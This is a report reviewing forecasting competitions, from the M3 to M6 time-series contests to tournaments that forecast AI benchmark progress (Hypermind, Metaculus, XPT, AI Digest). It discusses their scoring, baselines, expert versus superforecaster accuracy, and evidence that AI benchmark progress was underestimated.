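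The third competition, M3, used 3,003 series, and its entries included neural networks and expert systems. The organisers called it "a final attempt" to settle the question of accuracy. The most accurate entries included a commercial package and a new method called Theta. Theta's average percentage error was lower than that of Naive 2 by 2.46 points, simple exponential smoothing by 1.31 points and Box-Jenkins by 1 point. Theta's inventors described it in complicated terms, but Hyndman and a colleague later showed that it amounts to averaging a straight trend line and a form of exponential smoothing. The single neural network entry did poorly. In a 2006 follow-up contest on 111 of the same series, none of more than 60 algorithms beat the original M3 entrants. Hyndman's explanation is that even the longest of these series, with 126 observations, was too short to train a neural network.

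### Complex methods win M4 and M5

The fourth competition, M4, ran from January to May 2018 with 100,000 series, some of them weekly, daily or hourly. Only 50 of the 248 participants forecast all 100,000, according to the University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far-reaching contributions*. The main baseline, Comb, averaged three versions of exponential smoothing. Slawek Smyl of Uber won with a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step. The hybrid's average percentage error was 9.4% lower than Comb's.

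Makridakis and Petropoulos also report that the M4 winner improved on Naive 2 by 19.3%, and compare this with the small margins in earlier contests. But the M3 margins are differences in percentage points, while the M4 figure is a proportion, so the increase from M3 to M4 was smaller than it looks.

M4 overturned the belief that complex methods forecast little better than simple ones. The organisers had wrongly predicted that simple methods would come close to the best, but correctly predicted that standard machine-learning methods would do badly without adaptation to forecasting. According to *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (Bojer and Meldgaard, 2021), the top two entries benefited from cross-learning, in which one model learns patterns from many series at once. A neural network that can't learn much from a single series of 126 points can learn from thousands of them together. Combining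 forecasts also still worked well, since 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations, mostly of statistical methods.

The fifth competition, M5, moved to Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes the task. Teams predicted 28 days of sales for 3,049 products in ten Walmart stores. Including totals by product, department, store and state, there were 42,840 series to forecast. Teams also received prices, promotions and a calendar of events. To score each series, the organisers divided the forecast's average squared error by the average squared day-to-day change in past sales, then took the square root. Series with higher dollar sales counted for more.

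A South Korean undergraduate placed first among 5,507 teams with forecasts that averaged six machine-learning models for each series. The models used LightGBM, a program that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. The winning score was 22.4% better than that of the best baseline, which applied exponential smoothing to each product in each store and summed the forecasts. Only 415 teams, or 7.5%, beat that baseline. If every team had entered its most accurate attempt, 672 would have beaten it. The organisers suspect that many teams chose the wrong attempt because of misleading results on earlier data.

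Among the top 50 teams, the gain averaged 40% for total sales but only about 3% for individual products, whose daily sales are mostly noise. Rankings depended on the measure. The runner-up ranked near the bottom of the top 50 on individual products, while the eighth-place team was significantly better than most of the others when every series counted equally.

*Fathoming empirical forecasting competitions winners* (2022) argues that M5 was the first contest to break the rule of keeping methods "sophisticatedly simple". It doubts that this will happen again and notes that every competition has had a different winner. M4 had already cast doubt on the rule, and the point about repeat winners seems stronger, because a single win reflects luck as well as skill.

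### M6 and the difficulty of beating a market

Hyndman had complained that nobody had run a large contest on financial data. M6 did so, starting in March 2022. Every four weeks, twelve times in all, teams made forecasts for 50 US stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of assets that trade like shares. For each asset, they gave the probability that its return would rank in each fifth of the 100 assets. Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues report the results in *The M6 forecasting competition* (2023).

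The score works like the CRPS, but averages the squared gaps at only five thresholds, one for each fifth. Someone who gives every fifth a 20% chance averages 0.16, which served as the baseline. Someone who is certain that every asset will finish in the top fifth averages 0.40.

Of the 163 initial teams, 38 (23.3%) beat the forecasting baseline, and only three beat it in all twelve rounds. Eleven teams beat both the forecasting and investment baselines, but none improved on the forecasting baseline by more than 2.2%. Even the 38 teams that beat the forecasting baseline were overconfident. When they gave an outcome a probability well above 30%, it happened less often than they predicted.

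An average of the teams' forecasts beat the baseline, although more than three quarters of the individual teams did not. Averaging the best 5%, 10% or 15% of teams beat the winner, but this is weaker evidence for averaging because the organisers picked those teams after seeing the results.

M6 therefore qualifies the lesson of M4 and M5. Sophisticated methods did much better than simple ones where large datasets contained patterns that the simple methods missed, but only slightly better where thousands of investors had already acted on the public information. Better forecasts also did not reliably lead to better investment decisions in M6, where the correlation between teams' forecasting accuracy and investment performance was only 0.04.

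### Design choices that decide what a contest can show

**Concealed or live data.** Organisers can hide the end of a series they already have, or run the contest live and wait for the outcomes. Hidden data give results at once, but contestants may discover the answers. For contests like M4, Makridakis and colleagues advise against revealing dates, which could help someone recognise a series and look up the rest. Kaggle contestants can also tune their entries to the leaderboard scores, so Kaggle bases the final ranking on data not used for those scores. In a live contest, nobody can look up the outcomes in advance, and contestants can use any information they like. But live contests are slow and laborious, and only three of the seventeen competitions that Makridakis and colleagues review were live.

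**Rolling origins.** The origin is the date from which a forecast looks ahead. A contest with one origin tests one stretch of time, which may be unusual. A week of electricity demand in spring, for example, is a poor guide to winter demand. In a rolling-origin contest, the organisers move the date forward, reveal the new data and collect fresh forecasts. M5 judged teams on a single 28-day window, which its organisers later called a drawback. M6 used twelve origins. Repeated rounds wear people out. Only 26 of the 163 M6 teams submitted new forecasts every time, and 39 submitted only once. One remedy is to collect code instead of forecasts and run it from each new origin.

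How skilful a forecast looks depends on the baseline it is compared with. In M5, 48.4% of teams beat the naive forecast, 35.8% beat a seasonal version of it, and 7.5% beat exponential smoothing. Some commercial contests on Kaggle used even weaker baselines, such as a forecast of zero for everything.

**Prediction intervals.** In most competitions, entrants have submitted single numbers. M4 also let them submit 95% intervals, ranges that should contain the result 95 times in 100. The standard interval score for a 95% interval is its width plus 40 times the distance by which the result falls outside it, and lower scores are better. If the result is 83, a range of 60 to 80 scores 20 + 40 × 3 = 140, while a range of 50 to 90 scores 40. The two best M4 methods estimated uncertainty well, which surprised researchers because most methods make their intervals too narrow.

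**Published data and code.** Other researchers couldn't reproduce many of the M3 entries from their descriptions. After M4, the organisers reran almost half of the methods, including the top nine, and put the code online. The M5 organisers required code from most prizewinners but obtained descriptions of only 17 of the top 50 methods.

### Disputes over what the contests prove

Before M4 began, Hyndman proposed in *M4 Forecasting Competition* that entrants submit 99 percentiles and that the organisers score them with the CRPS. Makridakis replied, in comments that Hyndman published, that this requirement would have excluded more than 95% of methods. Hyndman answered that exponential smoothing and neural networks can both produce intervals. Makridakis also declined to make source code compulsory, because someone with a method for the stock market would then stay away.

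He later objected to the interval score as well. The original score can't be compared between series of different sizes, and he found the scaled version used in M4 ad hoc, with unknown properties. M5 largely met this criticism by holding a separate contest in which teams submitted nine percentiles and the organisers scored them with the pinball loss. *A white-boxed ISSM approach to estimate uncertainty distributions of Walmart sales* (2021) reports that the top scores were close, with 0.154 for the winner, 0.159 for the runner-up and 0.162 for the sixth of 909 entrants.

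A harder problem is knowing which other series a result applies to. Hyndman argues that organisers should define the population of series they sample from. Fildes, who calls himself a "competition sceptic", compares M4's daily business data with daily retail data that he had studied with a colleague. Exponential smoothing had an average percentage error of 1.7% on the M4 data and 11.1% on the retail data. The gain over a seasonal naive forecast was 15% in M4 and about 27% in the retail data. He concludes that each organisation should run a contest on its own data and use M4 only to decide which methods to include. He also wants researchers to study when a method works instead of which method is best overall.

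The organisers have accepted much of this. Makridakis and colleagues say that results from ten American grocery stores may not apply to a Chinese grocer, or even to another American one a few years later. As a partial solution, *Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data* (2021) suggests that forecasters find the contest series that resemble their own data and use the methods that did best on them.

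### Where the complexity question stands in 2026

The newest complex methods are time-series foundation models, large neural networks that train on huge collections of series and then forecast new ones without further training. Public contest data are a poor test of these models, which may have trained on the answers. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) cites a finding that only about 6% of 401 test datasets were not in the training data of any of 22 such models.

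The researchers therefore tested Google's TimesFM-3, released in August 2026, on series that didn't exist before the experiment. They simulated nine kinds of process, including steady seasonal patterns, sudden jumps and growth that levels off. For each kind, they generated 200 series at each of four history lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 observations), or 7,200 series in total. Each method forecast the next 12 steps. The researchers chose the main tests in advance.

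TimesFM-3, a foundation model, had the lowest average error in 16 of the 36 combinations, and classical methods won the other 20. The strongest classical method was an automatic version of ARIMA, the model family behind Box-Jenkins. TimesFM-3 was significantly better than it in 11 combinations and significantly worse in 9. TimesFM-3 was more reliable than the classical methods, because its error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method in a combination, while every classical method had an error at least 2.2 times the best in at least one combination.

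The largest failures of the classical methods are relevant to Priestley's argument that the right model is optimal. With 24 monthly observations, or two yearly cycles, automatic exponential smoothing had 2.7 times the error of a seasonal naive forecast, even though an exponential smoothing process had generated the data. The method could choose from the right family of models but had too little data to fit a seasonal one. With at least four cycles of data, automatic ARIMA was 21% to 24% more accurate than TimesFM-3 on one of the two seasonal processes.

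Results on real data were similar. On 1,000 monthly M4 series, TimesFM-3 was level with the entries that finished fifth to seventh in 2018, and the four best 2018 entries were ahead of every foundation model. On 101 economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, a period after its documented training data ended, TimesFM-3 had a higher average error than automatic ARIMA (0.607 against 0.540), but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

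Ebrahim and colleagues also tested whether forecasters can choose a method by finding similar series. For each M4 series, they used the ten most similar simulated series to predict whether TimesFM-3 or ARIMA would do better. The predictions had a correlation of 0.06 with the actual results, no better than guessing the same value every time. Researchers can describe the conditions that favour each method, but they can't yet use those descriptions to choose reliably for a single series.

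### What carries over to AI data

Makridakis and colleagues list ten attributes that organisers of a competition need to decide. Their "benchmarks" are baseline forecasts, not tests of AI systems. The table compares M5 with typical forecasts of AI progress on each attribute.

| Attribute | M5 | Forecasts of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Unit sales at one retailer | Test scores, events, adoption, revenue |
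| Diversity | Ten US stores, three product categories | Capability tests mostly in software, mathematics and security |
| Data structure | Sales that add up by product, store and state | Scores that jump together when a strong model appears |
| Granularity | Daily | A new point when a company releases a model |
| Data availability | 30,490 product-store series, up to 1,941 days each | Dozens of benchmarks, many only a few years old |
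| Horizon | 28 days | Months to years |
| Evaluation | Hidden data, one window | Live, usually one deadline |
| Measurement | Scaled squared error, weighted by sales | Brier score, CRPS or distance from a median |
| Baselines | 24 | "No change" or "the trend continues" |
| Learning | Code from most prizewinners | Written reasoning, where forecasters give it |

The biggest difference between these competitions and AI forecasting is the amount of data. Makridakis and colleagues consider it practically impossible to win a contest with 100,000 series by luck, while the 2025 AI Digest survey had eleven questions. AI data series are also short. Bojer and Meldgaard left one Kaggle contest out of their review because its series had at most seven observations, which they judged too few for time-series methods, and a new AI benchmark can easily have fewer. Cross-learning made up for short series in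 M4, but it needs thousands of series.

AI scores also arrive at irregular times. We could turn them into a regular series by recording the best score at the end of each month. The series would stay flat between records and jump at each new one. A forecast of "no change" would be right in most months but badly wrong over a year, so the horizon could decide whether a forecaster looks skilful.

Benchmarks with a ceiling are also difficult to forecast. One of the simulated processes resembles them, because its growth slows as it approaches an upper limit. In a longer test of 48 steps, with 200 past observations, the series had already levelled off near 200 when the forecasts began. All three foundation models in that test predicted a decline, and TimesFM-3's average forecast fell to 128. A naive forecast of no change had about an eighth of TimesFM-3's error. On a nearly solved benchmark, a no-change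 forecast is therefore a strong competitor to more sophisticated methods. Researchers often replace such a benchmark soon afterwards, and the new one has almost no history to forecast from.

The lessons about baselines and averages need far less data and carry over best to AI forecasting. M6 is the closest of these contests to AI forecasting because it was live, its information was public and its contestants made probability forecasts. It ran twelve rounds in less than a year, and by the last round only 28% of the teams were still submitting new forecasts. An AI contest on the same plan with one round per quarter would need three years to run twelve rounds.

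## Contests among human forecasters on AI benchmarks

Most of the early evidence on how well people forecast AI benchmarks comes from three contests. They were small compared with M5 or M6, and all three began before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In all three, forecasters expected slower progress on language benchmarks than AI companies then made. Their results are much less consistent about who forecast best.

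### Steinhardt's contest on Hypermind

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, opened the first contest in August 2021 on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. Entrants had until the end of September to predict the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool, split across the four years with more money for the later ones.

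Two of the four benchmarks tested language models. MATH consists of mathematics contest problems, and a model must produce the answer instead of picking from a list. MMLU is the multiple-choice test of academic knowledge described earlier. The other two were adversarial CIFAR-10, which measures how well a system recognises small images that an attacker has altered to fool it, and Something Something v2, which measures how well a system recognises actions in short videos.

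When the contest opened, the best score on MATH was 6.9%. The forecasters' central estimate was 12.7% for June 2022 and 52% for June 2025. Steinhardt, whose group had built the benchmark, was surprised at how high the 2025 figure was, since most people would score below 50%. The best score reached 50.3% in June 2022, almost three years ahead of the forecast. On MMLU, the forecasters expected 57.1%, and the best score was about 68%. Both results fell in the far upper tail of the forecasters' combined distribution. Video recognition also improved somewhat faster than they expected, but resistance to altered images improved more slowly than they expected.

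The size of the miss on MATH depended heavily on timing. Google published Minerva, which scored 50.3%, on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. If Minerva had come out a day later, the record would have been about 7%, and the 12.7% forecast would have been about six points too high instead of 38 points too low. Timing does not explain the miss on MMLU, because that record came from DeepMind's Chinchilla, which had been public for three months.

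Entrants may not have tried hard, since the prize for any one answer was small. Hypermind's awkward interface also capped the standard deviation they could enter on some questions, so very unsure forecasters could not show how unsure they were. Eli Lifland, who forecast in the contest, had complained about the cap in his notes on MMLU. He later estimated about a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% range with a freer interface. For MATH, he thought a freer interface would have made little difference and that the 50.3% result would very likely still have been above his 95th percentile.

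Under a logarithmic score, forecasters could be heavily penalised for such a cap, even though somebody else set it. If the result is 50.3%, a forecaster held to a bell curve centred on 12.7% with a standard deviation of 4 points would score 46.5, whereas a standard deviation of 15 points would give 6.8 (lower is better).

Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and an interest in AI, about $2,500 to forecast MATH performance in 2026. That is half of what all the Hypermind entrants shared for one benchmark over four years, and the group used a tool that allowed any shape of distribution. The 50.3% reached in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026, so neither a lack of effort nor the interface can account for how low the forecast was.

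The forecasters could have learned from LAMBADA, an earlier test in which a model guesses the last word of a passage. Accuracy on it rose from 7.3% in the first paper to 49% within a year. A forecaster who had collected several such histories would probably have given their MATH forecast a much longer upper tail. The reader who suggested this to Steinhardt admitted that it was easy to say in hindsight.

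Steinhardt believed that most machine-learning researchers would have done worse than the crowd. He considered himself more optimistic about progress than the typical researcher, and even he had found the crowd's forecasts aggressive. At least one person had told his group that MATH was a pointless benchmark because it was so far beyond any model. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the experiment as showing that both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress, but Steinhardt had no forecasts from researchers to score in this first round, so the evidence about experts is anecdotal.

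### The 2023 round

Steinhardt entered the next round himself. On 17 July 2022 he published his reasoning and his probability distributions for the MATH and MMLU records as of June 2023. He could then compare his forecasts with the Metaculus crowd's from the same date and with Hypermind's, which closed on 14 August.

In June 2023, the MATH record was 69.6%, set by a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further on mathematics, and the MMLU record was 86.4%, set by GPT-4. These results fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast distribution for MATH and the 66th percentile of his distribution for MMLU. The Metaculus crowd was slightly more optimistic than Steinhardt, and he judged that its forecasts were slightly better.

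Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, where their distribution was narrower than Steinhardt's and still contained the result. On MMLU the result was far outside their range, although they had four more weeks of information than he did and could read his post. In July their median forecast for the following summer had been 72.5%. Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two existing models, Minerva and Chinchilla, would already give 74.2%.

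A person who forecast in both this contest and the third contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), blamed less-informed traders and the cap on distributions. Hypermind's display of current scores may also have led uninformed forecasters to predict lower scores. The same person had skipped the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score many months before the public did, so part of what the crowd was trying to predict about 2023 had already happened inside OpenAI. Some readers thought insiders should bet because it would make the market more accurate, while others answered that insiders owe their company secrecy.

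Steinhardt ranked the Metaculus crowd and himself roughly level at the top, followed by the XPT's AI experts, the XPT's superforecasters and finally Hypermind's forecasters. This ranking is often repeated, but it deserves less confidence than it gets because it depends on only two questions. GPT-4 set the record on both, so they are close to a single test of who expected a model that good. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes Metaculus and Steinhardt as the best calibrated, but two results are too few to measure calibration. Steinhardt was also grading his own forecasts, though he had published them beforehand.

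His placing of the XPT groups is weaker still, because the XPT had asked about 2024 and 2030, not 2023. Steinhardt instead used the Metaculus crowd's forecast of August 2023 as a stand-in for the truth. He computed the chance, according to that crowd, that each benchmark would end up above a group's 95th percentile for 2024:

| Forecaster | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 25% | 50% |
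| XPT AI experts | 15% | 30% |
| Steinhardt | 7% | not given |

A well-made forecast should have about a 5% chance of such a result. By this measure, the superforecasters' upper limits were far too low, and the experts' were also too low. Steinhardt's median for MATH in 2024 was almost the same as the experts' (80.7% against 80%), but his 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%. He attributed the difference to practice at calibration. The method is reasonable as a stopgap, since the crowd had an extra year of information, but it grades some contestants by the opinion of another contestant.

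Steinhardt also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons, which few forecasters do. In 2022 he had listed several ways in which MATH scores could rise and thought they could easily add 14 points in total. The actual gain was about 19 points. A larger and better-trained model contributed, as he had expected, but he had forgotten that larger models usually also train on more data, and that a new record-holder could be worse than the old one in some respects. For example, OpenAI trained its model on 1.5 billion words and symbols of mathematical text, compared with 26 billion for Minerva.

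He traced another part of the gain to an accident. OpenAI had taught the model to write its solutions one step per line only so that researchers could separate the steps more easily. In other researchers' earlier work, a similar technique had raised scores on a set of school arithmetic problems from 74% to 82%. A list of planned improvements would not have included this one, which is a reason to leave room in a forecast for causes nobody has thought of.

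In 2022 Steinhardt had thought experts were worse forecasters than generalists, but this round, a year later, changed his mind. He suspected that experts who register a forecast are more likely to be right, and that people think harder about a written prediction with some money attached than about a casual remark. Both explanations limit what the result implies about AI researchers in general.

### The dispute over code tools

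In August 2023, six weeks after the deadline for that round, researchers reported that GPT-4 had scored 84.3% on MATH when it could write and run code. The text of Metaculus' question about MATH didn't seem to exclude such results. One of the benchmark's makers replied that a comment under an earlier Metaculus question had excluded them since the beginning of 2022.

The maker objected to calculators because they would change what the score measures. The problems come from contests that forbid calculators, and the human scores the group had collected came from people working without them. Some contests also have answers that are whole numbers below 1,000, so a program can try all of them. A model that writes such a program has shown that it can set up a search, which is a different skill from solving the problem. The maker did not object to calculators on MMLU, because many of the exams behind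 it allow them.

There is also a case for counting results obtained with code, because people who use AI systems care about what the whole system can do, and code is an ordinary part of that. A forecast of practical usefulness should count the 84.3%, but a comparison with contestants who work by hand should not. Which forecasters looked right depended on the rule about code. Steinhardt's median forecast for 2024 was 80.7%. The record with code passed it ten months early, while the record without code was still 11 points short.

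A question writer can say in one sentence whether models may use tools such as Python, but the dispute recurs with new benchmarks. In *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, Epoch AI objected in 2025 that xAI should not have reported results with Python on two contests that people take by hand. Scores on MATH now have little room to rise. Top models answered more than 90% of the questions correctly on the version run by Vals AI, a company that tests language models. Vals AI has archived that version and noted that the models may have seen the questions in training.

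### The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament

The second contest had far more questions, and most of them weren't about benchmarks. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned it in 2019. It ran on Metaculus, with a parallel version on Hypermind, and paid prizes. The 111 questions were about outcomes six months to more than six years ahead, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023, when one of the foundation's analysts reviewed the Metaculus crowd's forecasts.

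To test for bias, the analyst found where each result fell in the crowd's distribution. If the crowd is unbiased and well calibrated, about a tenth of the results should fall in each tenth of its distributions. The analyst reversed the scale on questions where a lower number meant faster progress. Over all 69 questions, the results were spread evenly enough that the analyst detected no bias.

The even spread concealed two opposite errors. The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers on particular topics. Economic indicators, such as the market value of certain technology companies, also came in slightly below the forecasts, but chance could explain that difference. In a regression, forecasts in each of the other three categories were significantly more optimistic than those for benchmarks.

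One reading is that AI systems improved quickly on well-defined tests while attention and money followed more slowly. The analyst doubted parts of this reading. The computing questions included the total computing power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Counts of new papers over half a year may depend more on conference deadlines than on the field's growth. Most of the questions also came due before ChatGPT or shortly after it. The finding that forecasters underestimated benchmark progress is therefore better supported than the other half, particularly since it matches Steinhardt's results.

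When the crowd was too optimistic, its misses were large, with the result falling below its 10th percentile more often than between its 10th and 50th. The analyst also found no big miss like the Minerva one, in which a paper published on the last day changed the answer.

The crowd's average logarithmic score was 0.70, on a scale where a flat distribution over the allowed range scores 0 and higher is better. About 70% of its forecasts beat that flat distribution. The average for all numeric questions on Metaculus was 2.17, so the crowd seems to have done worse on AI, despite the prizes. But the questions differed, and the score depends on the range the question writer chose. If a quantity is sure to land between 40 and 60 and the range runs from 0 to 1,000, anyone can get a high score without skill. In an earlier Metaculus series from 2019 and 2020, a mix of top forecasters and AI safety experts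 averaged 1.77 on eleven numeric questions, with no sign of bias. It is unclear whether they forecast better or had easier questions.

Forecasts were no less accurate on questions with about two years to run than on those with less than one. Accuracy also did not improve with the number of forecasters, but every question had between 25 and 100, which is probably enough that adding more would help little.

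### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT is the only one of the three contests designed to compare experts with generalists on the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons, climate and biology. They forecast 172 questions, from benchmark scores in 2024 to the chance of human extinction by 2100. On numeric questions they gave their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles.

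*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the discussion worked. Participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Later the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and everyone debated again and submitted new forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the process. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* describes four stages and explains that participants had incentives for persuasion as well as accuracy, to encourage them to write arguments that improved others' forecasts.

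Long-range questions, such as those about 2100, resolve too late for forecasters to be paid based on the outcome, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters earn money by predicting what other forecasters will say.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope was that experts' knowledge and superforecasters' skill would combine into shared estimates. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months. The experts' median probability of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The two groups' accuracy on nearer-term questions might settle the disagreement.

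By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute published the scores that September and summarised them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* For four AI questions, the summary gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual outcome. One of the benchmarks involved, QuALITY, tests whether a model can answer questions about long texts.

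| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score reached | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four but still did badly. On the olympiad, the experts' forecast had a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' had 0.95, where lower is better and a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. Christiano's 8% from February 2022 was almost the same as the experts' figure, and Yudkowsky's 16% or more was better than either group's.

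### How much four linked questions can show

The benchmark figures in that table are presumably the probabilities each group gave to a score at least as high as the one reached, since the probability of any exact score is close to zero. Such figures can't rank forecasters in general, because someone who expects faster progress always gives a higher probability, whatever the result. Here the experts' higher figures do show that they were closer, because both groups put less than 50% on every outcome. But the figures don't measure the size of the gap well.

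A bigger limit is that the questions are linked. Large language models produced the gains on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, and their successors won the olympiad medals. Somebody who expected such models to keep improving quickly would have done well on all four questions. If the questions were independent, we could multiply each group's probabilities together, and the outcomes would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. If all four depended on a single uncertainty, the ratio would be nearer to 2.5, which is the ratio of the two groups' average probabilities. The true ratio is somewhere between, probably nearer 2.5. With a correlation of 0.5 between any two questions, the four would count as 1.6 independent questions.

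The experts may also have known about more recent results, which is a different advantage from better judgement about the future. When the superforecasters first answered, in about July 2022, their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%. Most had evidently missed Minerva's recent score of 50.3%. They raised their forecasts in the later stages, after some participants had cited Steinhardt's results as a warning against underestimating progress.

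The pattern matches what Steinhardt and the Metaculus tournament found, so chance or one badly run contest is unlikely to explain why forecasters underestimated benchmark scores in 2021 and 2022. It is less clear whether this tendency has lasted. In the AI Digest survey for 2025, Epoch AI found the median forecast basically right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath but 20 points too low on Cybench.

### Why the experts led on AI and tied overall

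Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own subject were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

Part of the explanation is that the four questions are only about a tenth of the 38. If the experts led by half a standard deviation on each of the four, their overall lead would vanish if they trailed by only 0.06 standard deviations on each of the other 34. Many of those other questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, and the groups' scores hardly differ on such questions.

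On the climate questions, by contrast, both groups were much too optimistic, and the experts more so. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the experts' median was 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million.

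In both subjects the experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI benchmarks but less accurate on green technology. The experts in the two fields were different people, so they may not share a single habit. Specialists may tend to be optimistic about the technology they work with, or superforecasters may lean towards predicting small changes everywhere. Either tendency would make experts more accurate than superforecasters wherever progress is fast, but we could only use this if we knew in advance where that would be.

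Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That would put a typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

Individual forecasters did not beat two automatic baselines, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the choice of questions, many of which concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. A no-change forecast would have failed badly on MATH, where the record rose from 50.3% in July 2022 to 69.6% a year later, with another year still to run. A baseline can therefore win a tournament overall despite doing worse than forecasters on the questions that matter most to people forecasting AI.

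Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing the most accurate group. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, more than five times the difference in accuracy between the best and worst groups. But there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change baseline, and no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation. These results are consistent with the M competitions, where averages were hard to beat and simple methods did well on slow-moving series.

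### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk

The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped to use the early results to judge whose views about distant risks deserved more weight. It sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of the risk of various catastrophes by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the resolved questions give no reason to trust the people who worry most about AI over those who worry least, or the reverse.

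Scoring against actual outcomes has not supported an earlier suggestion that participants who were good at predicting other people's forecasts might also be more accurate. A contributor made the suggestion in a discussion of *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, noting that the participants who did this best also gave the lowest probabilities of AI catastrophe, which seemed to favour the sceptics. Karger and colleagues found that the most worried participants overestimated how worried other people were, and made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near one.

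A weak relationship could still exist despite the near-zero correlation, because scores on 38 questions contain a lot of luck, which lowers the measured correlation. If only a quarter of the variation in measured accuracy reflects lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.2 shows up as 0.1, too small to distinguish from zero with 169 people. The data are evidence against a strong relationship, but they cover only three years, and a person who forecasts well over three years may have no special insight into the next seventy-five.

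The next batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the experts at 9%. If he has, the experts will have given the actual outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. If he hasn't, the superforecasters will have given it only about 1.09 times the probability that the experts did (99% against 91%), which is almost no evidence about which group to trust.

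## Expert panels and open surveys

In 2021 and 2022, forecasters expected benchmark scores to rise much more slowly than they did. Two later projects give some evidence on whether people have corrected for that underestimate. AI Digest's yearly survey is open to anyone, and its organisers have settled all but one of the questions for 2025. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) recruits people for their credentials and surveys them every month, but many of its questions concern 2030 or later, so few have come due.

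### AI Digest's forecasts for 2025

The 421 respondents came mostly from AI Digest's own audience, and Epoch AI describes them as fairly junior. Four fifths of those with professional or academic experience in AI had five years or less. Three quarters of all respondents saw more than a 10% chance that human-level machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. A few respondents were well-known forecasters, including Ajeya Cotra, who finished third, and Peter Wildeford, who finished 14th.

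The table compares the median forecast for the end of 2025 with the outcome. The last column gives the error of a forecast that the best score known after OpenAI announced its o3 model would not change. Figures are percentages, except for RE-Bench, which has its own scale.

| Benchmark | Best score before o3 | Best score after o3 | Median forecast | Outcome | Error of the median | Error of no change |
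|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0 | 71.7 | 88 | 80.9 | 7.1 | 9.2 |
| Cybench | 35 | 35 | 62 | 82 | 20 | 47 |
| OSWorld | 24.5 | 24.5 | 60 | 72.6 | 12.6 | 48.1 |
| FrontierMath | 2.0 | 24 | 40 | 40.7 | 0.7 | 16.7 |

The median forecast beat the no-change forecast on all five benchmarks, although only narrowly on SWE-bench Verified. Four of the five outcomes were above the median, but this is weak evidence that forecasters still underestimate progress. The median was almost exact on two of those four, and a fair coin gives at least four heads in five tosses 19% of the time. The respondents were also unusually likely to expect fast progress, so their good result doesn't show that forecasters in general have improved.

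Two of the outcomes in the table are less certain than they appear. The RE-Bench score came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if tested. After Epoch AI published its analysis, the organisers raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecast's error.

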